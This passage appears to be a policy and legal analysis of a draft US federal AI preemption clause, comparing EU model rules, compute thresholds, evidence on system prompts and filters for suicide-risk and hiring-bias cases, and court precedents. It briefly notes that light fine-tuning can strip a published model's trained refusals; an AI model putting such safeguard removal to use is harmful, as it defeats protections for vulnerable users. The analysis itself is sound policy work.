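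The same is true of testing. The definition covers evaluation only "prior to deployment", so a state could probably order the developer to retest its model for hacking ability before adding tools in September, though it could not have ordered a test before the March release. The later test may well be more informative, since much of the model's hacking ability comes from the tools. But if the developer had published the weights in March, anyone could have added the tools, and a warning in September would have come too late.

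The draft's federal duties follow such changes more closely than section 121 does. A developer would have to publish a new report on a frontier model before or when deploying it with a "substantial modification". A new feature could count as one if it called for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. If a licensed auditor concluded that new abilities had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have seven days to tell the government. Section 121 confusingly uses the same phrase for changes to weights, but a court should be able to distinguish the two meanings because section 121 adds the words "of the weights or other parameters".

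### Europe's line between models and systems

The European Union's AI Act also treats models and systems differently, but the difference does not depend on a release date. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The company that provides such a model has duties for it. If another company builds the model into a product for the European market, the first company keeps those duties and the second takes on the duties for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

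Europe can therefore regulate a model's provider before and after release under one law, so it has less need to decide when development ends. That line mostly allocates duties between companies in Europe, whereas section 121 would allocate power between governments. A European company that misjudges the line may fail to do paperwork it owed, while a state legislature that misjudged section 121 could end up with an unenforceable law.

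Retraining still raises the question of who provides the new version. The Commission answered it in non-binding guidelines of 18 July 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*). Under them, when the original provider trains its model further, or has someone else do so on its behalf, the result always counts as the same model, whether the training happens before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes this as the model's "lifecycle". The chatbot developer's January and June versions would therefore be one model in Europe.

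A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Under the guidelines, a modification indicates such a change if it used more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls this an "indicative criterion", so it is not quite a fixed rule. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission presents the threshold more firmly and expects companies to cross it only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the new provider's duties would cover only its own modification.

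### The one-third threshold applied to the hiring tool

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Suppose the published model has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training then took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

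The hiring-software company fine-tunes all the weights on 200 million tokens of job applications and hiring decisions. This takes about 8.4 × 10^19 operations, or one 75,000th of the computation used in the original training. The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 25,000 times as much text as it has, to reach the European threshold. It would not become the provider of a new model under that threshold, but section 121 would probably make it a developer.

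The company also has to know how much computing the original developer used. If it can't find out or estimate the figure, it has to use a fallback threshold, which Freshfields gives as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Assuming this model has no systemic risk, the fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22, about 63 times lower than the threshold based on the real figure. The hiring-software company would still be far below it. But a company that used 10^23 operations would count as a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure.

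Congress could write a similar threshold into section 121, which would largely resolve the customer's case. The hiring-software company would no longer be a developer, so its fine-tuning would not be development, and a state could require it to check its training data for age bias. Companies would also lose the incentive to fine-tune lightly for legal protection. But small companies that fine-tune models could face different rules in different states.

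The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of what a modification does. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it originally. Training the same model on trillions of tokens of Finnish text might change little besides its ability in Finnish. European regulators can allow for this, because their legal test is whether the change is significant, and the computing figure is only an indication of that. A boundary between federal and state power would need to be more predictable. A fixed computing figure would meet that need but would often be a poor guide to the risk. If section 121 included one, states could at least regulate companies that use little computing to strip out a model's safeguards.

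The threshold would not help with the other cases. In-house use involves no modification to measure, and adding tools or reasoning time uses no training compute. The threshold also wouldn't cover the chatbot update in June, because in Europe it doesn't apply to the original developer. If Congress copied Europe's "same model" rule instead, the update would clearly come after deployment, but states would gain power over most retraining of released models, which would undo much of what section 121 is for.

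A clearer version of section 121 would treat any change the original developer makes to a model's weights as development, no matter when it is made. It would also say that a company deploys a model when it starts using it, even in-house, and that giving testers access doesn't count as deployment. The states could then no longer argue, as the present wording lets them, that retraining after release is theirs to regulate.

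The July bill avoids most of the problem because the subjects listed in section 9 do not depend on a release date. The bill still requires the Commerce Department to issue criteria within 180 days for when a change to a frontier model counts as a substantial modification, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Those criteria would determine when a developer must publish a new report, but they would not affect when a state loses its power to legislate.

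## Whether rules on use can be met without retraining the model

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Neil Chilson disagree about how many state rules a company could obey only by retraining its model. ARI says discrimination "cannot be patched at the application layer", while Chilson argues in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that companies can comply with the vast majority of state AI rules without changing the model. The question is partly one of engineering, and researchers and developers have published measurements that help answer it, mostly for chatbots.

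### Six places to change what a product does

Two of the six places are in the weights, which the developer can change through the pretraining data or the fine-tuning. The other four are outside the model, and a single message to a chatbot may pass through all four.

When a user sends a message, an input filter may check it. The filter is usually a classifier, a small model trained for one task, such as spotting signs of a crisis. The software then places the operator's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of the conversation and passes everything to the main model. An output filter can check the draft reply and block it. The interface can also show the user other information, such as a banner with a helpline number. Staff may later review conversations that the filters flagged. In hiring, a recruiter may make the decision instead of the software.

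How many of these a deployer controls depends on where it gets its model.

| | Rents a model on the developer's servers | Runs a model with published weights | Trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the developer offers it | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Yes, on top of the developer's own | Yes | Yes |
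| Interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any deployer can also switch to a different model, which is often the easiest way to get different weights.

A filter is usually a trained model too, so the division is less clear than it looks in the table. Under section 121, the company that trains a filter would be its developer. A state could therefore require a chatbot company to screen messages for signs of a crisis, but it could not write rules specifically for how the filter's developer trains it.

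### A chatbot and a suicidal user

Suppose a state requires chatbot operators to recognise users who may be suicidal and to respond safely. The state would have to define "safely" itself. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, says the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or respond to them appropriately. Researchers also use different standards, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

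A better system prompt is the cheapest measure. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. They sent each post in four ways: alone, with a label describing its content, with a protocol that clinicians helped write, and with both. Another AI model checked every reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or recommending an irrelevant service.

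When the models received only the post, between 18% and 64% of each model's replies to posts from a Reddit forum on suicide had at least one fault. The protocol significantly lowered the rate in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. When the models received both the protocol and the label, the rate on the Reddit posts fell to between 2% and 3% for every model. The label alone did not help on those posts. Four of the eight models did worse with it, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 56% to 72%. A state rule that required operators to detect suicidal users, but not to tell the model how to respond, might therefore achieve little.

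Those tests involved one post and one reply, and longer conversations are harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the cleanest comparison, because the company tested the same weights with and without the system prompt it uses on its own website. When single messages suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, the model's replies were safe more than 99% of the time with or without the prompt. In long conversations with a simulated user, the prompt raised the share of conversations that Fable 5.1 handled appropriately throughout from 60% to 94%. The share rose from 69% to 90% for Opus 5 and from 63% to 90% for Sonnet 5. The margins of error are wide, up to 14 percentage points either way, but for each model the ranges with and without the prompt do not overlap.

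Anthropic wrote both the prompt and the test, so another company's prompt might help less. But a company that rents the model doesn't get Anthropic's website prompt with it, and Anthropic urges such companies to add comparable safeguards if their users may be in distress. Some of them may be offering the model without such safeguards, the version that scored 60%, so a state rule for operators could do a lot of good.

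A filter can add instructions during a conversation when they are needed. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested one built at Sword Health, a digital health company where most of them work. A classifier reads each message along with the conversation so far. If it detects a risk of self-harm or violence, a second model checks whether the danger is current, because people also exaggerate or talk about the past. If the danger seems real, the software adds a clinical protocol to the main model's instructions.

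The researchers generated 662 conversations between AI models and simulated patients, some with this safety layer and some without. Five psychologists rated the conversations without knowing which had used it. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5-chat responded to risk properly 62.9% of the time on its own and 88.5% with the layer. For Qwen3.5-27B, a model with published weights, the figure rose from 28.3% to 87.5%. The gap between the two models presumably came largely from how their developers had trained them, and a layer outside the weights cut it from almost 35 points to one.

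The size of the benefit is uncertain, and for GPT-5-chat it could be anywhere from 7 to 50 points. The layer missed 8% of the risky conversations and flagged 15% of the safe ones. Risk may also be easier to detect in simulated patients than in real ones.

### What developers have achieved by training

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a GPT-5 update released on 3 October 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. OpenAI then tested the model on over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The previous GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response in 77% of them, and the updated one in 91%. Clinicians counted 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

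OpenAI also estimated that responses falling short of its standards in these conversations had dropped by 65% in actual use. That figure is weaker evidence about training, because at the same time the company expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and started reminding users to take breaks. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

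Anthropic has reported gains from training as well. Its *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) reports that, in tests without a system prompt, Claude Opus 4.1 handled 56% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately and the later Opus 4.5 handled 86%. In long conversations testing misuse in elections, Anthropic (2026) reported that its small model Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately 93% of the time without a system prompt and Haiku 5.5 did so 99% of the time. Adding the website's system prompt didn't improve Haiku 5.5's result.

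A newer model can also perform worse than an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports a score of 58% on long conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, compared with 70% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a regression, although the margins of error overlap. A deployer that rents its model would need to repeat its own tests whenever the developer replaces the weights.

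The June document also contains some of the best evidence for ARI's position. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the model's system prompt to correct several faults its reviewers had found. The new prompt made the model less likely to suggest a diagnosis that the user had not mentioned. It had less effect on replies that treated self-harm as an effective way to cope, and Anthropic said it might have to address those in training. Fable 5.1 still had a similar fault in September, and more changes to the prompt only partly corrected it. Neither the prompt changes nor whatever training the newer model received had fully solved the problem.

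A deployer with a fault like this could try a different model. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes how four chatbots replied to the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 immediately asked about her safety. Later in its conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested distractions and did not refer her to help, and Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines but partly validated her suicidal thoughts. These are single conversations, so they don't establish which model is safest, but they suggest that a deployer should compare models before choosing one.

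Some improvements combine training with changes to the surrounding software. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about warning signs in a user's conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes if a serious concern comes up later. Another company could build something similar around a rented model, but OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context carefully. In suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 39%. OpenAI did not report how much of the gain came from the notes and how much from the training.

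### A hiring tool that passes 30% of women and 50% of men

Suppose an employer runs a hiring tool on applications from 200 women and 200 men, and the tool passes 60 of the women and 100 of the men. The pass rates are 30% and 50%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method puts one group at a disadvantage. A gap this large among 400 applicants is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 women and 20 men, the same rates could easily be a coincidence.

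The employer can calculate all this from each applicant's sex and result, without seeing the model's weights or training data. With the software company's help, it can also look for the cause by rerunning the same applications with one change at a time. If removing names makes no difference, names are probably not the problem. The system prompt might contain a sentence telling the model to reward unbroken employment. If the tool passes 42% of the women and 49% of the men without that sentence, the ratio would be 0.86, and the two companies would have removed most of the gap by deleting it. ARI is wrong to rule out such repairs.

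If every variation leaves the ratio near 0.6, the model may be giving higher scores to phrases that are more common in men's applications, or the men who applied may have had more relevant experience. To find out, the employer would want to know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, but it doesn't have that information. The software company could try another model, and if the gap disappeared, the first model was probably part of the problem. Switching models might be enough to fix the tool, but it would not explain why the first model scored women lower, which only the developer can investigate.

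The employer also can't simply adjust the scores. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different pass marks because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Passing 20 more women would raise the ratio to 0.8, but lowering the pass mark only for women to do so would probably be illegal. Federal law is less strict about age. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the age discrimination statute lets employers favour older workers over younger ones.

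Lowering the pass mark for everyone would avoid the prohibition but make the tool much less useful. If women's and men's scores follow bell curves of the same width, pass rates of 30% and 50% imply averages about half a standard deviation apart. To reach a ratio of 0.8 with a single pass mark, the employer would have to pass about 66% of the women and 83% of the men. That is nearly 300 of the 400 applicants, up from 160.

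The developer's general tests for bias may not help either. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, a standard set of questions about stereotypes. In one of them, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old greet new members of a book club, and the model has to say which of them was forgetful. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and the model got every question of this kind right. But this is weak evidence of how it would score a 60-year-old's application under a particular employer's criteria.

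### Models without a product around them

System prompts and filters protect only people who use a product that contains them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without them, so any remaining protection has to come from training, but a little more fine-tuning can remove trained refusals.

The effect of leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data appears to last longer than that of safeguards added later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data showed far less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated areas. These models also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text,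 lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so a product built on them would need filters too.

Frontier models are much larger, and the result may not hold for them. But deployers can't take this precaution themselves, because it has to happen before the model exists. They can at most choose a model whose developer took it.

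### Which duties a deployer can meet alone

Notices, age checks, parental controls and human review require no change to a model's weights. For example, OpenAI (2025) says it automatically sends ChatGPT users it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version of the service. A state could require companies that rent models from developers to adopt all of these measures.

A deployer can also meet a duty to follow a crisis protocol, like the one Chilson describes in Idaho's law, and the studies suggest that a good protocol helps considerably. A duty defined by results would be harder to meet. If a state required chatbots to respond properly in 95% of crises, a small operator might do everything right and still fail because of the model it rented. ARI mentions laws under which a chatbot must not be capable of encouraging self-harm. No company could be sure of complying with such a law if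 it were read literally, because neither retraining nor filtering can guarantee every reply. A court or regulator would probably have to read it as requiring reasonable precautions, many of which a deployer could take without retraining.

Whether ARI's claim about child sexual abuse material holds depends on who controls the software. In Anthropic's September tests of long conversations about child safety, the system prompt raised the share that Fable 5.1 handled appropriately from 84% to 100%. Those were text conversations, but a company that offers an image generator can also add a safeguard without retraining the model, by checking each picture before showing it to the user. A company with a voice generator could require proof of a singer's consent before copying the singer's voice. Someone who downloaded the weights and ran the model at home could skip both precautions, so ARI is largely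 right that the developer of a published model has to act before release.

An employer that screens applicants with a model can measure and report pass rates by group and have a person review rejections. It can often reduce a gap between groups by changing its criteria or switching to another model, so a state could reasonably require it to try. If a state required the employer to explain why a rented model scores women lower, the employer could rule out its own instructions and data but would then depend on the developer's records.

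## How courts have read similar lines in other federal laws

Some chatbot companies could obey a state rule about their products only if the developer of their model trained or tested the model differently. Whether section 121 displaced such a rule would depend on how a court read the words "specifically regulating".

Under a facial test, a judge asks what the state law names and regulates on its face, so a law addressed to chatbot companies is a law about chatbots. Under a functional test, the judge asks what the law makes people do in practice, and the same law might count as regulation of development. The two tests give the same answer for most laws. They give different answers for a law like the hypothetical purchasing law, which bound employers but could be satisfied only by a developer's test.

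### Bullock's prediction and Chilson's reply

Charlie Bullock expects courts to apply the functional test. He considers "specifically regulating" narrower than "relating to", a phrase Congress has used before that covers any state law with a connection to the federal subject or a reference to it. He also considers it broader than "expressly regulates", which he reads as a facial test in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal statute on junk email. He concludes that section 121 would probably displace any state law that works mainly to regulate development, along with any that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. Otherwise, he argues, a legislature could escape the ban by careful drafting.

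In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, Neil Chilson replies that even if Bullock is entirely right about the test, that might not matter much. Because the ban covers only models, he expects it to reach very few state laws under either test. He also doubts that a court would say a rule about AI systems "specifically" regulates model development just because someone had to change a model to comply. In his view, a legislature that regulates chatbots and hiring tools is not evading the draft, because the draft expressly leaves those subjects to the states.

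Chilson and Bullock agree on more than their exchange suggests. Chilson accepts that courts will not let states avoid preemption through clever wording. Bullock accepts that the exemption for later activities, together with the word "specifically", would probably protect some laws that affect development without targeting it. They still disagree about laws that regulate products but that nobody can obey without the developer's help.

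One of the sponsors seems to read the clause more broadly than a facial test would allow. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists California's watermarking law as partly preempted, although that law concerns the images, audio and video that people generate with finished products. A staff document binds no court, but this one counts against the view that the ban reaches only laws about training.

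### A ban on selling meat

Bullock's main precedent is about whether California could regulate how slaughterhouses handle pigs that cannot walk. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing requirements on a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations" that add to or differ from the federal ones. In 2008 the Humane Society released an undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and electro-shocking sick cows. California then strengthened an older law to ban slaughterhouses from buying or receiving animals that could not walk, butchering them for food, or selling their meat. Slaughterhouses also had to kill any such animal they held humanely and at once. The federal rules let a slaughterhouse keep a pig that could not walk and turn it into food if an inspector approved the carcass.

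In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, Kagan (2012) held for a unanimous Court that the Federal Meat Inspection Act displaced California's rules for pig slaughterhouses. Most of the case was easy because the rules governed what workers did with animals on the premises. The ban on sales was harder because, as the federal government acknowledged, states can usually regulate a slaughterhouse's commercial sales. The Humane Society also argued that the ban took effect only after slaughter, so at most it gave the company an incentive to work differently.

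Kagan answered that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to operate as the rest of the California law required. If the ban were upheld, she wrote, any state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way, which would "make a mockery" of the federal clause.

The timing argument would be no stronger for AI, because a company offers a chatbot after the developer has finished testing the model, much as a slaughterhouse sells meat after butchering the pig. But California's sales ban was part of a statute full of direct orders to slaughterhouses, and violations carried a $20,000 fine and a year in jail. A chatbot company that rents its model, by contrast, is not the developer. The meat clause is also broader than section 121, since it covers any additional or different requirement for a slaughterhouse's operations and has no limiting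 word like "specifically".

Kagan also distinguished outright bans on slaughtering horses for food. Two appeals courts had upheld such bans, though the Court did not rule on them. Under such a ban, nobody delivers horses to the slaughterhouse, so the state does not need to dictate what happens inside. But pigs often become disabled on the way there or after they arrive, and California's law dictated what workers had to do with them.

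On that reasoning, a state law banning companion chatbots for children would be more likely to survive preemption than a law allowing them only if the developer had tested the model in a prescribed way. The second law is milder, but it regulates how the developer works.

### Rules that bind the buyer

*National Meat* leaves open what happens when a state punishes someone other than the company whose work Congress wanted to protect. The Supreme Court had addressed that question earlier, in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). The Clean Air Act prohibits states from enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles", though California can seek federal permission to do so. The air quality agency for the Los Angeles area had required operators of street sweepers, buses, rubbish trucks and other fleets to buy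 only vehicles that ran on cleaner fuels or met strict emission limits, but it had not told any manufacturer what to build.

The lower courts upheld these rules because the rules bound buyers rather than manufacturers. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer's right to sell a federally approved vehicle means nothing if nobody may buy it, so a standard can be enforced through orders to buyers as well as orders to manufacturers. In *National Meat*, Justice Kagan cited this case to support the ruling on the sales ban.

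The Court applied similar logic to deliveries in *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008). Congress had barred state laws "related to" the services of trucking companies. Maine required tobacco sellers to use only delivery companies that checked the recipient's age, and the Court unanimously held that Maine was in effect regulating the delivery companies.

These two cases weigh against the purchasing law, because an employer is in the same position as the fleet operators and tobacco sellers. A state's best reply is that both federal clauses used some form of "relating to", and Bullock himself calls the language in his precedents broader than section 121's.

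States may also be able to avoid preemption when they buy AI themselves. The Supreme Court sent the Los Angeles case back without deciding whether every application of the rules was invalid, and in 2007 a federal appeals court upheld them for state and local government fleets. A government that chooses its own buses is acting as a customer. A state could make the same argument if it required its agencies to buy only hiring tools built on tested models, but it could not use that argument to extend the requirement to private employers.

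### Gas pipes and gas stoves

In 2019 Berkeley, California, banned gas pipes in most new buildings. Federal law sets efficiency standards for appliances such as stoves and water heaters, and displaces local rules "concerning the energy efficiency" or "energy use" of those products. A trial judge upheld Berkeley's ban because it set no standard for any appliance. In *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. The panel reasoned that a stove uses no gas in a building without gas pipes, so banning the pipes regulated the stove's energy use just as banning the stove would.

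A comparable AI law might forbid data centres in the state to run any model that had not passed a certain test. It would bind neither the developer nor the company offering the chatbot, but it could still make the developer run the test. Under the Berkeley panel's approach, regulating the developer indirectly through data centres would not protect the law from preemption.

Other judges have found the Berkeley decision too broad. When the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, Judge Michelle Friedland wrote in dissent that "energy use" is a technical measure of an appliance's design, which stays the same whether or not a building has a gas pipe. In 2025 a federal trial judge in New York rejected the panel's reading and upheld a city law that keeps most gas appliances out of new buildings. Because a functional test can produce opposite results even with the word "concerning", the Berkeley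 decision is a weak basis for predicting how courts would read "specifically".

### What "expressly regulates" leaves to the states

The CAN-SPAM Act displaces any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except laws against falsity or deception in those messages. It preserves state laws that are "not specific to electronic mail", including trespass, contract and tort law. A state cannot set its own rules for honest marketing email, but a marketer who overloads someone's servers can still be sued for trespass.

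*White Buffalo Ventures v. University of Texas* (2005) is the email case closest to the problem in section 121. An online dating service obtained students' addresses through a public records request and sent them lawful advertisements. The university, a state body, blocked the messages under its policy against unwanted solicitation. The dating service argued that the federal act displaced the policy. But another provision of the act left internet providers free to refuse email, and the university provided its students' internet access. The appeals court thought the two provisions supported opposite answers and resolved the doubt in the state's favour by presuming that Congress had not meant to displace state law. After the Supreme Court's 2016 remarks about express preemption clauses, a state could rely less confidently on that presumption.

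The email act gives some support to both sides of the argument about section 121. Congress used "expressly" in that act when it wanted judges to look at a state law's terms, and it would be choosing a different word in section 121, which helps Bullock's argument. But the email act also uses "specific" to describe laws that single out email. If "specifically regulating" has a similar sense, section 121 would reach only laws that single out model development and not a law about chatbots in general, which is close to Chilson's position.

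The phrase "specifically targeting" appears in section 121's findings as well as the official summary, so a court might give it some weight. But a legislature can target developers with a law that names only their customers, so the phrase doesn't clearly favour a facial test.

### What "generally applicable" may mean

Section 121 also preserves state laws "of general applicability". The phrase appears in most preemption proposals, and lawyers disagree on what it covers. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) says the only certainty is that the phrase describes laws that do not single out AI. A frontier safety law fails that test because it puts new duties on AI companies alone.

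The doubtful laws fall in between. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against unauthorised commercial use of their voices, covers copying by any technological means, so its text is general. But legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made voices easy to copy. Bullock also raises older laws that were written without AI in mind but burden it far more than other technologies. His institute found no case that settles either question, and he expects courts to disagree.

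Lists of examples of general laws help only in easy cases. Trahan's office names civil rights, workplace protections, copyright, child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy. A draft statute by Ball, an AI policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House, lists consumer protection, contract and criminal law, among others. But a state could add an AI rule to any of these bodies of law. If it amended its civil rights act to require bias tests of hiring models before release, a court would presumably judge the amendment by itself, and the amendment would not be general even though the act as a whole still was.

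Regulators can create the same difficulty without a new statute. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general had written detailed guidelines for advertising air fares and proposed to enforce them through general consumer protection laws. The airlines pointed to a federal clause displacing state laws "relating to" their rates, routes or services. The states argued that Congress meant to displace only laws specifically addressed to airlines. The Supreme Court disagreed because the clause contained no such limit.

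Section 121 distinguishes general laws from laws that single out AI models, both in the word "specifically" and in the exemption for general laws. An attorney general could almost certainly sue a developer under a general consumer protection act for lying about its tests. Guidelines under the same act on which tests all developers should run would be harder to defend, because they would single out AI models.

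The exemption would help states most under a facial test, which looks only at a law's wording. A law requiring safety tests of "any interactive product for children" would then count as general, even if chatbot companies bore nearly all the cost. If judges looked at purpose or effect instead, they could treat it as an AI law despite its broad wording.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power, the standard example of field preemption, divides authority in a comparable way. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government regulates radiation safety, while states keep their traditional powers over electricity, such as deciding how much the state needs and what it should cost.

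In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until there was a proven way to dispose of their waste. The utilities argued that this was a safety rule. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that a state could not halt construction out of concern about radiation. But California had given an economic reason for the law. Without somewhere to put the waste, it said, plants might have to shut down and electricity would become expensive. The Court accepted that reason without searching for a hidden motive and upheld the law.

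The Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining, which the federal act leaves to the states when it takes place on private land. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit in the state argued that the legislature's real concern was radiation from milling the ore and storing the waste, which the federal government regulates. The company lost six to three. Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, refused to strike down a mining law based on legislators' reasons for passing it. Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues agreed with the result but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motives went further than the case required. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, thought Virginia was using its authority over mining to regulate milling and waste storage.

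Roberts's objection is close to Bullock's reading of section 121, and only three justices accepted it, which should encourage the states. But Virginia's ban on mining, like the horse bans, kept the federally regulated activity from arising. The ban left Virginia with no ore to mill and set no rules for milling. California's pause on nuclear plants was similar, since the state refused all new plants for the time being rather than dictating their design. Neither case protects a state that allows a product only if its maker builds it in a certain way.

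### Cars whose driver is software

Since 1966 the federal government has set safety standards for the design and performance of new cars, and states have licensed drivers and written traffic laws. Once a federal standard is in force, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of a car's performance only if it is identical to the federal one.

A self-driving car doesn't fit this arrangement, because the system that drives it is part of the vehicle. In 2016 the federal road safety agency told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" under some of the agency's standards. California used its power over who may drive on its roads to regulate manufacturers. It requires a manufacturer to certify that it has tested a driverless car and is satisfied that the car is safe before the public can ride in it.

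An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 showed how the two kinds of authority overlap. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California responded to the software's behaviour by suspending Cruise's permits, much as a state might suspend a person's licence. Cruise recalled the same software in 950 vehicles under federal law, as a manufacturer might recall faulty brakes.

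California's permit rules closely resemble a law that lets companies offer only tested chatbots. They can coexist with the federal statute partly because its preemption clause applies only where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance. When California wrote the rules, no federal standard covered how well software drives. Section 121 has no such condition, so it would displace state rules even where the draft creates no federal rule to replace them.

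Congress has considered a broader clause for cars. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. States would have kept their laws on licensing, insurance and traffic, unless those laws unreasonably restricted design, construction or performance. The drafters saw that a state could use its licensing laws to regulate design, and the exception would have let courts stop that. The Senate never passed the bill, so no court has decided what "unreasonable" means in it.

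### A chatbot whose model lacked a test

Suppose a state bars companies from offering its residents a chatbot unless the developer of the underlying model tested before release whether the model encourages self-harm.

The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives draft favours the state. It preserves any law "governing the implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of a product or service that incorporates a model. A chatbot is such a service, and the state's law governs who may offer it. The meat act had no comparable protection for laws on sales.

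The Supreme Court has also read exemptions of this kind literally. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), a federal statute barred states from punishing employers of unauthorised immigrants "other than through licensing and similar laws". Arizona passed a law to suspend and revoke the business licences of such employers. Opponents argued that the state was punishing employers and calling it licensing. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three because Congress had left licensing to the states and Arizona had acted through licensing.

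If a court read "offering" just as literally, however, the ban would block very little. A state that wanted certain chemistry papers kept out of training data could forbid anyone to offer a chatbot trained on them. It could turn almost any rule on training or testing into a condition of sale in the same way. Kagan rejected this tactic for meat in *National Meat*, and a developer challenging such a law would rely heavily on that case.

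A court could give effect to both parts of section 121 by separating rules about the product from rules about how someone built the model. The word "offering" would still protect many state rules, including requirements for notices, age checks and crisis protocols, as well as outright bans. It would not protect a condition that consists entirely of something the draft defines as development. On that reading, the invented law would probably be preempted, because the definition lists evaluation before deployment as an example. *Whiting* makes this less certain, and a judge committed to the literal text could uphold the law.

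It should not matter much whether the company offering the chatbot built the model or rented it. If it built the model, the case would closely resemble *National Meat*, because the company would effectively be receiving an order about its own production. If it rented the model, the case would be more like *Engine Manufacturers*, which was decided the same way.

The state would do better to ban chatbots that fail a test of the finished product. Under Bullock's reading, this version might still be preempted if companies could pass only by having the model retrained. But the Clean Air Act preempts standards for a product, while section 121 preempts regulation of an activity, and a rule about how a chatbot responds lets the company decide how to comply. The measurements of system prompts and filters suggest that many companies could improve their results without changing the weights. A court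 would therefore have good reason to treat the ban as a rule on use.

The sponsors' public statements do not settle the matter. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin said the draft would set a national standard for how developers build models while preserving states' ability to protect children. A law on chatbots and self-harm falls under both the national standard and the states' ability to protect children.

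Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence to the savings clause. It could treat a condition on offering a product as regulation of development if only an act before the model's deployment can satisfy it. This would preempt the first version of the law but preserve the second wherever a company could comply by improving a prompt or filter. Or Congress could preserve every condition on offering a product, but states with large markets would then influence how developers test their models.

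## Which state laws fall on each side

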